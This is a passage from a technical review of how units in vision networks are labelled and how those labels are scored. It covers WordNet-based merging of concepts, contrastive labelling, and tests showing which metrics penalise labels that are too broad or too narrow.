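- A label needs at least 10 images to stay in the dataset.

General synonyms would otherwise join things that have little in common. Suppose one dataset lists "machine" as a synonym for "car" and another lists it as a synonym for "sewing machine". Because of this shared synonym, the program would put cars and sewing machines into a single mask. If the images show 60 cars and 40 sewing machines of equal size, a unit that responds to all the cars and nothing else would have an IoU of 0.6 with the merged concept, instead of 1 with cars alone.

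Merging true synonyms has almost no downside. It would have removed the difference between "autobus" and "bus", the labels Ramaswamy and colleagues got when they used two datasets to label the same unit.

Dropping the words for position loses information. One of Broden's source datasets has the label "left front cat leg", which becomes "cat" and "leg" in Broden. A compositional explanation can still pick out cat legs with "cat AND leg", because the two masks overlap there, but no formula can pick out front legs, because no remaining mask separates them from back legs. The best label for a unit that responds only to front legs is therefore "leg", with a low score.

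La Rosa and Gilpin apply a similar rule after the search, when they compare labels from different word lists. They treat two concepts as the same if the concepts share at least one synonym. They don't mention excluding general synonyms, so this rule could match two different concepts. It didn't affect their main comparison of human and model masks, which used one word list for both.

### Merging under a broader word

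Merging synonyms can't reconcile the labels "cdplayer" and "videoplayer", which name different things of a similar kind. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore looked for hypernyms, or more general terms, that covered both concepts in a disagreement. They used WordNet, which groups words with the same meaning into a node and links each node to more general ones.

1. **Map each word to a node.** Many ADE20K classes come with a list of synonyms from WordNet, so the program picks the node that has the most words in common with the list. For a class without synonyms, it takes the word's most common meaning. La Rosa and Gilpin then checked the results and corrected five words by hand: water, cushion, van, plate and radiator.
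2. **Find the differing concepts.** The program lists the concepts in a unit's human-mask label that are missing from its model-mask label. It ignores the order of the concepts.
3. **Search for a shared hypernym.** From the missing concept, the program follows the links upward and checks whether they meet the links from any concept in the other label. All paths meet eventually, at the top of the hierarchy, so the program rejects about 40 terms as too general. These include "object", "container" and "piece of furniture".
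4. **Rename and make new masks.** The hypernym replaces the narrower words throughout the list, and the program makes new masks with the shorter list.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 until the program found no more hypernyms. This took three rounds and reduced the list from 150 concepts to 101.

Suppose the photographs contain 60 vans and 40 trucks of equal size, and one unit responds to all of them. The annotators name every vehicle correctly, but the segmentation model labels 20 of the vans as trucks. The unit's label is then "van" with the human masks and "truck" with the model masks, each with an IoU of 0.6. If "motor vehicle" replaces both words, the two labels agree and each has an IoU of 1.

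A second unit responds only to the 60 vans. Before the merge, its label was "van" under both sets of masks, with an IoU of 1 for the annotators' masks and 40/60 = 0.67 for the model's. After the merge, its label is "motor vehicle" under both, with an IoU of 0.6. The labels already agreed before the merge, and now they wrongly imply that the unit activates on trucks. The shorter list has no word that would correct this error.

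The list of rejected terms controls how much detail the procedure loses. If the narrowest term covering both "bed" and "sofa" is "piece of furniture", which is on the list, the two labels stay separate. Accepting that term would settle more disagreements, but it would also erase the difference between a bed and a sofa, which is useful to a network that has to tell bedrooms from living rooms. La Rosa and Gilpin chose the rejected terms themselves, so the limit on merging reflects their judgement.

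"Cushion" and "pillow" remained separate even though they are much closer in meaning than many pairs with a shared hypernym. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute this to gaps in WordNet. The procedure follows only the links that WordNet's editors entered, so it doesn't matter that the two objects look alike or that people use the words interchangeably. The choice of node in step 1 may also have contributed, because "cushion" has several meanings, each with different hypernyms.

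Step 4 can also change CAT-Seg's outlines, not only the names. The human mask for a hypernym is made by joining the narrower masks, but CAT-Seg draws new masks from the new words, and its outline for "motor vehicle" may differ from its old outlines for "van" and "truck". A disagreement could disappear because of the new outlines even if the old names didn't cause it. Joining CAT-Seg's existing masks would avoid this problem.

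The procedure removed almost a third of the names but resolved differences for only 4% of the concepts in the labels. Even some of that 4% may be due to the shorter list, because having fewer names tends to raise agreement whatever the names mean. If the only name were "thing", every pair of labels would match. Merging names at random until 101 remained would measure this effect, but La Rosa and Gilpin don't report such a test.

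A language model can also map one set of labels to another. In *Auto Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a segmentation system generates its own names for the regions in an image, and a language model builds a dictionary that translates these names into a dataset's fixed list. A program then renames the pixels using the dictionary. A language model might recognise that "cushion" and "pillow" are close in meaning without a link in WordNet. But the dictionary translates each word the same way in every photograph, so it can't treat a "cushion" on a sofa differently from one on a bed.

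### Adding broader words without removing narrower ones

Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoid some of this loss by keeping the original words. They linked Broden's object labels to WordNet and gave each hypernym a mask made from the masks of the words below it. If the annotators marked only dogs and cats, the mask for "animal" in an image $x$ is

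$$L_{\text{animal}}(x)=L_{\text{dog}}(x)\cup L_{\text{cat}}(x).$$

This requires no new drawing, because every pixel that shows a cat also shows an animal. The 672 object labels became 1,177 concepts.

Joining the mask for a specific term to the mask for its broader WordNet term corrects one problem with naming granularity. When annotators label some dogs "beagle" instead of "dog", a unit that responds to every dog gets a lower score. WordNet places "beagle" below "dog", so joining the masks returns the beagles to the "dog" mask, and the annotators' choice of name no longer lowers the unit's score. The beagle mask remains available for a unit that responds only to beagles.

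Keeping both words also makes some disagreements easier to interpret. If one label is "cat" and the other is "animal", a researcher can see from WordNet that "animal" includes "cat", but must still find out whether the unit responds to other animals.

The new masks contain only what annotators have already labeled. If the photographs show giraffes that nobody labeled, the "animal" mask leaves them out, and a unit that responds to all animals gets too low a score. The method also works only from narrow labels to broad ones, because a mask for "dog" doesn't show which dogs are beagles.

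Some of the added concepts may have identical masks. In Massidda and Bacciu's example, WordNet places "canine" between "dog" and "carnivore", and "feline" between "cat" and "carnivore". If dogs and cats are the only annotated animals, "canine" has the same mask as "dog", and "carnivore" has the same mask as "animal". Both words in each pair then have the same IoU with any unit, so IoU can't be used to choose between them. When Massidda and Bacciu tested AlexNet, more than half of the concepts matched to a unit by IoU had masks made by joining other masks, even with low cut-offs. Some of these matches may be different names for the same pixels.

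### Words that appear in the same photographs

La Rosa and Gilpin used co-occurrence, with cut-offs of 75% and 50%, only to classify the pairs they couldn't unite using WordNet. Using co-occurrence as a rule for merging words would be a mistake.

"Traffic light" and "road" pass the higher cut-off. Suppose the traffic lights in a photograph cover 200 pixels and the road covers 20,000, with no overlap, and a unit is active on exactly the traffic lights. Its IoU with "traffic light" is 1. If the two concepts shared a merged mask, its IoU would be 200/20,200, or about 0.01. This is below Bau and colleagues' 0.04 cut-off, so the unit would no longer count as a detector of any concept.

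Some label pairs would pass a co-occurrence test by chance. If walls appear in 90% of a set of indoor photographs and floors appear independently in 85%, both appear in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. Comparing the observed rate with this expected rate would remove such pairs, but not "traffic light" and "road", because traffic lights tend to stand beside roads.

### A separate word list for each level of detail

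With separate lists, a segmentation model can assign both "animal" and "cat" to the same pixel, because it processes each photograph once per list. In the earlier example of 50 cats and 50 dogs, the user could put "animal" in one list and "cat" and "dog" in another. If the model then recognises the animals correctly, the animal unit and the cat unit both have an IoU of 1 with their correct labels, instead of 0.65 and 0.7. The second list needs "dog", or a catch-all word such as "other", because a model that must name every pixel might otherwise call the dogs cats.

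La Rosa and Gilpin recommend that no two words in a list can describe the same thing. This rule is easy to follow for "animal" and "cat" but harder for "mug" and "cup", where people disagree about which objects each word covers. Putting "cake" and "dessert" into separate lists would work, although neither is a more detailed version of the other.

They also require that no word appear in more than one list. The mask for a word depends partly on the other words in its list, so "water" could get two different masks if it appeared in two lists. This rule can exclude useful words. In the bird experiment, adding ADE20K's words to each list would have given the model suitable names for the surroundings, but it would have repeated those words across the lists. Extra lists also take time. CAT-Seg needed about 25 minutes for each of the eight lists used on the bird photographs.

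Labels at several levels can complement one another, as they do for unit 19 of the bird classifier. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the unit's second-highest activation range three times, first with all the lists together, then with only those for species, colours and shapes, and then with only the one for parts. They concluded that the unit responds to certain species and coloured birds, and also to specific parts of those birds. The species label and the parts label describe the same activations at different levels, though a researcher who saw only those two labels might think they disagreed.

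The label from all the lists had the highest score. We would expect this for any unit, because a search across all the lists includes every formula from a single level. The combined label can still leave out something the unit detects, since it holds at most three concepts. For example, a bird part might match the unit well but add few new pixels to the species already in the formula, so the search would choose another concept.

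Separate lists also let researchers compare human-mask and model-mask labels level by level. If one label is "wing" and the other is a species, separate searches over parts and species could show whether the labels agree at each level. The drawback is that a unit then has several labels and no single answer to what it detects. The comparison also requires human-drawn masks at every level, and these rarely exist for parts.

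### Adding a missing word

When the list of concepts has no word for what a unit detects, La Rosa and Gilpin look for the missing concept. They take the concept in the label that they suspect is wrong and compare it with the activations that the label's other concepts miss.

1. Find photographs in which the whole label applies, the concept is present and the unit is active. Highlight the concept's mask to see what the concept contributes.
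2. Keep only the part of the label that human and model masks agree on. Find photographs in which the unit is active but this shorter label doesn't apply, and highlight the active regions.
3. Compare the two sets of photographs by eye. If the active regions show something for which the list has no word, add one.
4. Make new masks for the changed list and run the search again.

Showing photographs with large highlighted regions first is meant to make the comparison easier, but it could make a researcher overlook a small object such as a traffic light.

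La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words for a channel that was labeled "trade name" but appeared to respond to shops and shop windows. The new label included those words and had a higher IoU than the old one.

Adding "shop window" to the possible labels improves the model-mask label, but it can increase the difference from the human-mask label. ADE20K's annotator didn't mark shop windows as a separate class, so no human-mask label can contain the term. A fair comparison would require someone to outline the shop windows in the photographs by hand, which model masks are meant to avoid.

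After "shop window" is added to the list, the model can also apply it to pixels it previously called "building" or "windowpane". La Rosa and Gilpin warn that uncertain pixels can get a different name even when the new word seems unrelated. In their experiments, the neuron labels hardly changed except for the concepts after AND NOT. They expect larger changes when the new words fill serious gaps in the list.

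After adding a word for one unit, a researcher should recompute the labels of the others. Otherwise, two units in the same layer could have labels based on different masks. Recomputing takes up to two minutes per unit, or up to 17 hours for the 512 channels of the scene classifier.

### Can words chosen after seeing the activations be trusted?

A person who labels a unit after seeing its activations on a set of photographs may choose a word that fits those photographs by chance. This is a form of overfitting, and the label would score high on those photographs but lower on new ones.

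La Rosa and Gilpin argue that the label stays faithful to the unit because the user can't force an unsuitable word into it. The user changes only the word list. The segmentation model then makes a mask for the new word, and the search discards the word if its mask matches the activations less well than the concepts already available.

Because the search keeps a new word only if its IoU is higher than the present label's, a user can't simply write in a preferred explanation. The search can still overfit, because it tests the new word on the same photographs the user inspected to come up with it. Suppose the present label has an IoU of 0.090, and a user tries 20 other words that would each average 0.085 on new photographs. On the inspected photographs, chance raises or lowers each score, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Each word then has about a 16% probability of beating 0.090. If the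 scores vary independently, the probability that at least one of the 20 does so is about 97%, and the search will keep that word even though it is worse than the old one.

The warning that new words can change other words' masks also weakens the argument. A word that doesn't appear in the final label can still affect it, because being in the list changed the masks of the words that remain.

A separate set of photographs would provide a better test. A researcher could use half of ADE20K's 2,000 validation images to find new words and the other half to compare the old and new labels. If the new label still scored higher on the second half, chance would be a much less likely explanation. La Rosa and Gilpin don't report such a test. In the shop window case, visual evidence also supports the word, so the risk of a chance result is probably smaller than with a long series of guesses.

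### Contrastive labelling

Some automatic descriptions are made without masks, so changing a list of masks can't correct them. For these, Bouanani and colleagues use their pairs of similar images, one that activates the unit and one that doesn't, to avoid labeling the unit with something that only appears alongside what it detects. They published their scoring method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), in April 2026.

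Let $p$ be the embedding of the activating image and $n$ the embedding of its counterpart, both scaled to length 1. CSP calculates

$$v=p-\gamma\,(p\cdot n)\,n.$$

The product $p\cdot n$ measures how similar the two images are. The formula subtracts from $p$ what it has in common with $n$, and $\gamma$ sets how much of this to subtract, from 0 for none to 1 for all. CSP then adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly, and chooses the candidate label whose embedding best matches the total.

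Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for "web" and one for "spider". An activating image shows a spider on a web and has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its counterpart shows a spider without a web and has the embedding (0, 1). Without subtraction, the activating image's "spider" value is larger. With $\gamma=0.5$, its embedding becomes (0.6, 0.4), so the "web" value is larger. With $\gamma=1$, it becomes (0.6, 0), leaving no "spider" component.

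Bouanani and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature like this. Other methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures of spiders didn't activate it strongly. CSP labeled it "spider web". The fifth most activating photograph showed a web with no spider, and the comparison images included spiders and insects but no webs.

#### Better candidates

CSP can only choose from the labels it receives, so Bouanani and colleagues also tested whether a vision-language model produces better candidates when given the comparison images as well as the activating ones. The model produced three labels for each of 200 features. Of these 600 labels, 529 were distinct with both sets of images, compared with 390 with only the activating images.

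Random errors could also make labels more varied, so the researchers measured how well each label predicted the unit's activations. The predictions improved with all but one of the vision-language models they tried. The largest gain was over 18%.

#### Activation and specificity

To test the final labels, Bouanani and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of each label and measured the unit's average activation on them. The table gives this average as a percentage of the unit's highest activation in the probing dataset, and each row covers 200 units. The first four columns of results use class names from a large image collection as candidate labels, and the last adds the candidates from contrasting images. SemanticLens chooses the word closest to the average embedding of the activating images, without any contrast. Linear Explanations fits a model to the unit's whole range of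 activations.

| Units | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Linear Explanations | CSP | CSP with contrastive candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 channels | 36.2 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| ResNet50 channels | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 34.4 | 41.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Top-K | 53.2 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 62.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, standard | 33.4 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.3 |

CSP has the highest average in every row, though it leads CLIP-Dissect by only about one percentage point for the ResNet101 and the standard autoencoder. The difference is statistically significant when Bouanani and colleagues pool the units from all four networks, but this doesn't establish an advantage in each network separately. The new candidates also help the other methods. They raise CLIP-Dissect's result for the ResNet50 from 31.1 to 38.9, an increase larger than CSP's lead over CLIP-Dissect with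 the original candidates.

A unit that activates on almost everything would do well on this test whatever its label. Bouanani and colleagues therefore also measure specificity, by comparing the generated pictures with 500 random photographs. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. With the original candidates, CSP and Linear Explanations both averaged 0.87, CLIP-Dissect 0.84 and SemanticLens 0.81. With contrastive candidates, CSP reached 0.90 and Linear Explanations 0.88.

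Random photographs are an easy comparison. Few of them show spiders, so a spider-web unit could score well with the label "spider" if the generated images of spiders also showed webs. Pictures of spiders without webs would be a harder test of whether the label is specific enough.

CSP came second on a third measure. Bouanani and colleagues used SigLIP, another image-and-text model, to score how well each label fitted a set of real photographs, then correlated those scores with the unit's activations. Linear Explanations averaged a correlation of 27.6% and CSP 24.2%. CSP builds its label from the unit's strongest activations, so the label may describe those well but miss part of what the unit does at lower activations.

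#### Subtracting too much

The comparison images sometimes share part of the concept that the unit detects. For a feature that responded to elephants, the comparison images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them fully removed so much of the animal concept that CSP labeled the feature "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, the label was "african elephant". Similarly, if a unit responds only to a cat in a carton, comparison with ordinary cats could leave just "carton", although a carton alone does not activate the unit, and neither does a cat.

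Skin photographs made the problem worse because they closely resemble each other. Bouanani and colleagues labeled 64 features of a model that detects skin cancer, and the activating and comparison images had an average similarity of 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$ times as long as the original. Small accidental differences between the photographs can then strongly influence the label.

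When the dataset's eight diagnoses were the only candidates, full subtraction gave a correlation of 12.2%, compared with 21.5% for CLIP-Dissect. When the researchers added contrastive candidates and halved the subtraction, CSP reached 25.3% and CLIP-Dissect 22.9%. The standard errors are about 2.2 points, so CSP's lead is uncertain. The best subtraction strength evidently depends on the images, and tuning it on the units used for evaluation brings back the overfitting problem.

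None of the three measures uses human-written descriptions, so the results don't show that contrastive labels are closer to what people would write. They could be further away. For one ResNet50 channel, Linear Explanations produced "palm" and CSP produced the more specific "thatch palm". People tend to prefer general names, so a person describing the same photographs might well have written "palm tree".

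## Scoring a label that is too broad or too narrow

Bouanani and colleagues compared several methods, two of which labelled the same ResNet50 channel "palm" and "thatch palm". To choose between these labels, a researcher needs a score that falls both when a label is too broad and when it is too narrow. Many common scores fall in only one of these cases, so they favour either broad or narrow labels regardless of what the unit responds to.

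### Comparing activations with a concept

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues describe the evaluations in 19 studies with one framework. They assume that a reader should be able to tell from a label which images activate the unit strongly. They test a label by comparing two vectors, which are lists with one number per image. The activation vector holds the unit's activation on each image. The concept vector holds a 1 for each image that contains the concept, a 0 for each that doesn't, and a number in between when this is uncertain. A metric turns the two vectors into a score.

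Evaluations differ in the metric, the images, the source of the concept vector, and whether each entry stands for a whole image or a single pixel. Network Dissection, for example, uses IoU as its metric, takes the concept vector from annotators' masks, and uses one entry per pixel. Oikarinen and colleagues advise researchers to score a label on images other than those used to produce it, to avoid overfitting.

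Two simple metrics, precision and recall, need a yes-or-no activation value for each image, so the researcher first counts the unit as active only on some top share of the images, ranked by activation. The researcher then treats the label as a prediction of when the unit is active.

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{active images with the concept}}{\text{all active images}}\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{\text{active images with the concept}}{\text{all images with the concept}}$$

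A label that is too broad has high recall and low precision, and a label that is too narrow has the reverse. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the neuron as a predictor of the concept.

The activation coverage and detection accuracy that La Rosa and Gilpin report are recall and precision counted in pixels. For their bird classifier, the vague labels from the closed-vocabulary segmenter had much higher recall than the more specific labels from the open word list, so judging by recall alone would have favored the vague ones. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that the usual crowd ratings of a unit's top images measure only recall.

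### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit activates on the first three, so its correct label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three active images show animals. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because every dog and every cat activates the unit. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than all the other labels.

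The example assumes that the annotations are complete. Suppose instead that the annotator missed the cat, a case that isn't in the paper. The concept vector for "pet" then marks only the two dogs, so it is identical to the vector for "dog". Both labels have an IoU of 2/3, and no other metric could separate them, since its inputs would be the same for both. If the researcher breaks the tie by choosing "dog" instead of the better label, "pet", a reader will wrongly conclude that the unit ignores cats.

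### Removing and adding labels at random

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two tests that they could run on thousands of units. Each test makes a unit's correct concept vector worse and checks whether the metric's score drops.

- **The missing labels test** changes each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with a probability of one half. The result resembles a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pet unit.
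- **The extra labels test** changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the concept covers about twice as many inputs. The result resembles a label that is too broad, such as "animal".

A metric's result is the percentage of units for which its score dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran both tests on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers, concept detectors for photographs of birds, and two language models. They also simulated ideal units that match a concept exactly. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% on both tests, with both real and simulated units.

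The table gives the averages for real units. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the activation agree. Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest.

| Metric | Missing labels test | Extra labels test | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% | No |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% | No |
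| Mean activation difference | 59.81% | 99.34% | No |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.61% | 99.46% | Yes |

Of the 18 metrics, only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. It equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. Correlation measures how closely the two vectors rise and fall together. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting each vector's average first. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision and recall over all cut-offs for deciding that the concept is present.

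Recall scored 0% on the extra labels test because adding labels can never lower it. Precision scored 45.73% on the missing labels test, which is close to chance. If 80% of the images with a concept activate the unit, then about 80% of a random half of those images will too. For about half of the units, the share in the random half will be slightly lower than the original share, so the score drops.

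#### Where IoU barely passes

IoU's 93.62% is an average over eight settings. It scored at least 95% on the missing labels test in seven of them but failed in the eighth, the final layer of a ResNet18 that classifies places. There it scored 56.77%, little better than precision's 48.13%.

Oikarinen and colleagues don't explain this result, but a strict activation threshold could cause it. In the earlier example, a unit's active pixels make up 0.5% of a dataset and all lie inside a concept that covers 5%, so the IoU is 0.1. Removing a random half of the concept's pixels reduces the intersection to 0.25% and the union to 0.5 + 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.75%, so the IoU only falls to 0.09. Doubling the concept's pixels instead would cut the IoU to 0.05. When a unit is active on far fewer pixels than the concept covers, IoU behaves much like precision and falls much more for a label that is too broad than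 for one that is too narrow.

This applies to mask-based labels too, because Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, while concepts such as walls and sky can cover a much larger share of the pixels. None of the eight settings used masks. Their vector entries stood for whole images or, in the language models, pieces of text, so the paper does not directly measure how IoU performs pixel by pixel.

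#### Real categories in place of random ones

Nobody would name a random half of the dogs in a dataset as a category, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real categories from WordNet to check whether this matters. In the extra labels test, they replaced the correct concept of each of 1,000 units with the smallest broader category that contained it. In the missing labels test, they used 400 units whose correct concepts were broader categories and replaced each concept with its largest subcategory.

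| Metric | Missing, random | Missing, real | Extra, random | Extra, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.3% | 92.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 44.2% | 43.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5% | 97.4% | 0% | 64.5% |
| IoU | 96.8% | 91.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

The five successful metrics stayed above 90% with real categories. Oikarinen and colleagues call the two sets of results essentially identical. The same metrics pass in both, but some scores differ. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, rose from 0% to 64.5% on the extra labels test. Real broader categories may often be more than twice the size of the original concept, which would make the error easier to detect than a random doubling.

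### Why rare concepts defeat most metrics

Most of the failures occur because a concept appears in very few of the images. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on 10 of 10,000 images and 0 on the rest, and the correct label applies to exactly those 10. The table shows what happens to four metrics when the label loses half of its images or gains 10 wrong ones.

| Metric | Correct label | 5 images missing | 10 images added |
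|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy hardly changes in either case because the label is still right about the thousands of images that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. Balanced accuracy barely changes when the label is too broad, because the 10 added images are a tiny share of the 9,990 inactive ones. Mean activation difference barely changes when the label is too narrow, because the five missing images join 9,990 inactive ones and raise the average activation outside the concept by only 0.0005. IoU drops to 0.5 in both cases because it ignores the images that lack both the concept and the activation.

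Most metrics do much better with common concepts. In the simulations, every metric except recall reliably detected the extra labels when the concept appeared in a tenth of the inputs and the researchers used all the inputs. The metrics also did better on the bird concepts, each of which appeared in at least 5% of the photographs. But a researcher seldom knows in advance how often a unit will activate, and sparse autoencoder training often favors features that activate very rarely.

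How researchers sample inputs can also make a good metric unreliable. To save labelling costs, some researchers compute correlation on a small set of inputs, half strongly activating and half random. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 inputs of each kind, correlation's result on the extra labels test fell from 99.92% to 60.26%. In the example with 10,000 images, 25 random images have about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 10 wrong ones, so the error usually won't affect the score. Researchers can still choose more of the strongly activating images if they weight the results to correct for the imbalance.

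### Units with known concepts

A metric needs to pass both tests, but one that responds to missing and extra labels could still rank an unrelated label above the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on units whose correct label they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where training assigns each unit one class.

They used each metric to score every pairing of a unit with a candidate label. The 1,000 units and 1,000 class names make a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. They measured how consistently each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one, and guessing gives a result near 0. They set aside 5% of the units to choose settings such as the activation threshold and used the rest for the comparison.

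Correlation averaged 0.8765 over ten settings, the highest of all the metrics. Cosine similarity averaged 0.8666, AUPRC 0.8406, and IoU and F1 0.8140 each. Correlation and cosine similarity may do better than IoU because they use the full range of activations, while IoU needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits every unit.

Precision averaged 0.8039, almost the same as IoU, although it failed the missing labels test. Most settings didn't offer a broader or narrower version of the correct label, so precision's bias towards narrow labels did little harm. The next table shows the effect of adding such alternatives. The first column of results is for an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The second is for the same classifier with 400 broader categories added, both as candidate labels and as units.

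| Metric | Classes only | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.9989 | 0.0832 |
| Precision | 0.9989 | 0.8592 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.9989 | 0.8759 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9994 | 0.1866 |
| Correlation | 0.9998 | 0.9399 |

All five metrics looked nearly perfect when the candidate labels were only classes. When broader categories were added, the score for recall fell to 0.0832. A unit that detects one breed of dog has the same recall with that breed, with "dog" and with "animal", so recall can't rank the correct label above the broader ones. An evaluation that offers only mutually exclusive labels can therefore make a metric look reliable even if the metric can't show how specific a label should be.

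Cosine similarity came second overall, but unlike correlation, it is sensitive to a constant added to every activation. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the units in a model that detects bird concepts. This leaves the differences between images unchanged, and the next layer could cancel it out, but cosine similarity's result fell from 0.8985 to 0.0443. The constant makes every unit appear active on every image, so each unit matches concepts that are present in almost every image. Correlation subtracts the average first, so its result stayed at 0.8883.

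These results come mostly from final layers, where the correct answer is known from training. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden units may behave differently. For the hidden layers in the missing and extra labels tests, they had to choose the "correct" concept themselves and used the one with the highest IoU. This choice may have favored IoU in those two settings, where IoU scored at least 99.79%.

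### Testing labels with generated images

Free-text labels such as "thatch palm" often have no annotated dataset from which to build a concept vector. One solution is to generate pictures of what the label describes and see whether they activate the unit. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a general evaluation procedure.

1. Give the label to an image generator, which makes 50 pictures. For networks that classify objects, the prompt asks for a realistic close-up photograph.
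2. Record the unit's average activation on each generated picture and on each image in a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images for the network's own task.
3. Compare the two groups of activations. One score is AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control image does. The other is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control group.

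The procedure easily distinguishes correct labels from random ones. For 50 output units of a ResNet18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.47 for random class names. The generated images activated the units about as strongly as real photographs of the same classes, so the test doesn't seem to depend on oddities in the generated images.

A label that is too narrow is harder to detect than a random label, which is nearly always about something else. Suppose the pet unit has an activation of 1 on pets and 0 on everything else, and 5% of the control images show pets. For the label "dog", all 50 generated pictures show dogs and activate the unit more strongly than 95% of the control images do, so the AUC is 0.95 by Kopf and colleagues' formula. For "pet", the generator draws dogs and cats, and the AUC is also 0.95. For "animal", if only half of the pictures show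 pets, the AUC drops to 0.475. The broad label is therefore penalised, but the narrow one scores the same as the correct one.

Even a label that is too broad might score well. If the image generator produced mostly dogs when prompted with "animal", that label would score almost as well as "dog" for a dog neuron. The score depends on which images the generator tends to produce for a word, as well as on the word's meaning.

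#### Incomplete concept vectors

Oikarinen and colleagues trace the preference for narrow labels to the concept vector. The vector has a 1 for every image generated from the label and a 0 for every control image, even those that show what the label describes, so it is already missing labels before anyone tests it.

IoU would wrongly penalize a correct label for each control image that shows the concept, so it would penalize broad labels more than narrow ones. Suppose a unit activates on all coffee mugs, the label is "coffee mug", and the control set includes 50 photographs of mugs. The unit activates on 100 images, but the concept vector marks only the 50 generated images, so the correct label has an IoU of 0.5. For a broader concept that appears in 6,000 control images, a correct label would have an IoU of only 50/6,050, or less than 0.01.

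Researchers use AUC and mean activation difference when the concept vector is incomplete, because missing labels have little effect on either score. When Kopf and colleagues removed the correct class from the control images, the scores barely changed. The same insensitivity keeps the metrics from detecting a label that is too narrow. In the missing labels test, CoSy's version of AUC dropped for only 52.81% of units and mean activation difference for 59.81%, compared with more than 99% for both in the extra labels test.

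The AUC results that Bouanani and colleagues report for their contrastive method have this weakness. If a channel responds to palms in general, changing its label from "palm" to "thatch palm" would not lower the AUC, and it could raise the mean activation if thatch palms activate the channel most. Some of the method's advantage could therefore come from narrower labels rather than more accurate ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues likewise used CoSy in 2026 to evaluate LINE, which chooses its labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit. The search and the evaluation therefore both tend to score narrow labels higher, although LINE's final step, which tries a more general term, may reduce this bias.

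#### Labels that are hard to draw

A label can also score low because the image generator can't draw it. Kopf and colleagues compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, a method that chooses labels by their AUC on annotated images. For 50 hidden units of a ResNet18, MILAN's labels had an average AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.93 for each of the other two. MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and Kopf and colleagues suspect it scored low largely because these are hard to draw. If a unit does respond to white areas, the test may reject a correct label. INVERT may have had an advantage because it optimises AUC, which CoSy also uses to score labels.

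#### Combining two sources

Generated pictures of a concept show whether it activates the unit but not what else does, so they provide good evidence of a label's precision and little evidence of its recall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two as F1. Crowd ratings of a unit's most activating images could be used to estimate recall. In the pet example, "dog" would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, giving it an F1 of 0.8, compared with 1 for "pet".

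A second option is to have another model check every image, including the control images, for the concept. This fills in the missing labels, so researchers can use IoU or correlation. However, the scores then depend on how well that model recognises the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried combining metrics that fail different tests. The harmonic mean of AUC and its inverse, the version used in CoSy, passed both tests with simulated units. With real units, it scored 95.64% and 99.77% on the two tests in one classifier, but 89.05% on the missing labels test in another, slightly below the pass mark. Combining recall with AUC didn't work, because both are weak on the extra labels test.

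### A good metric with a faulty concept vector

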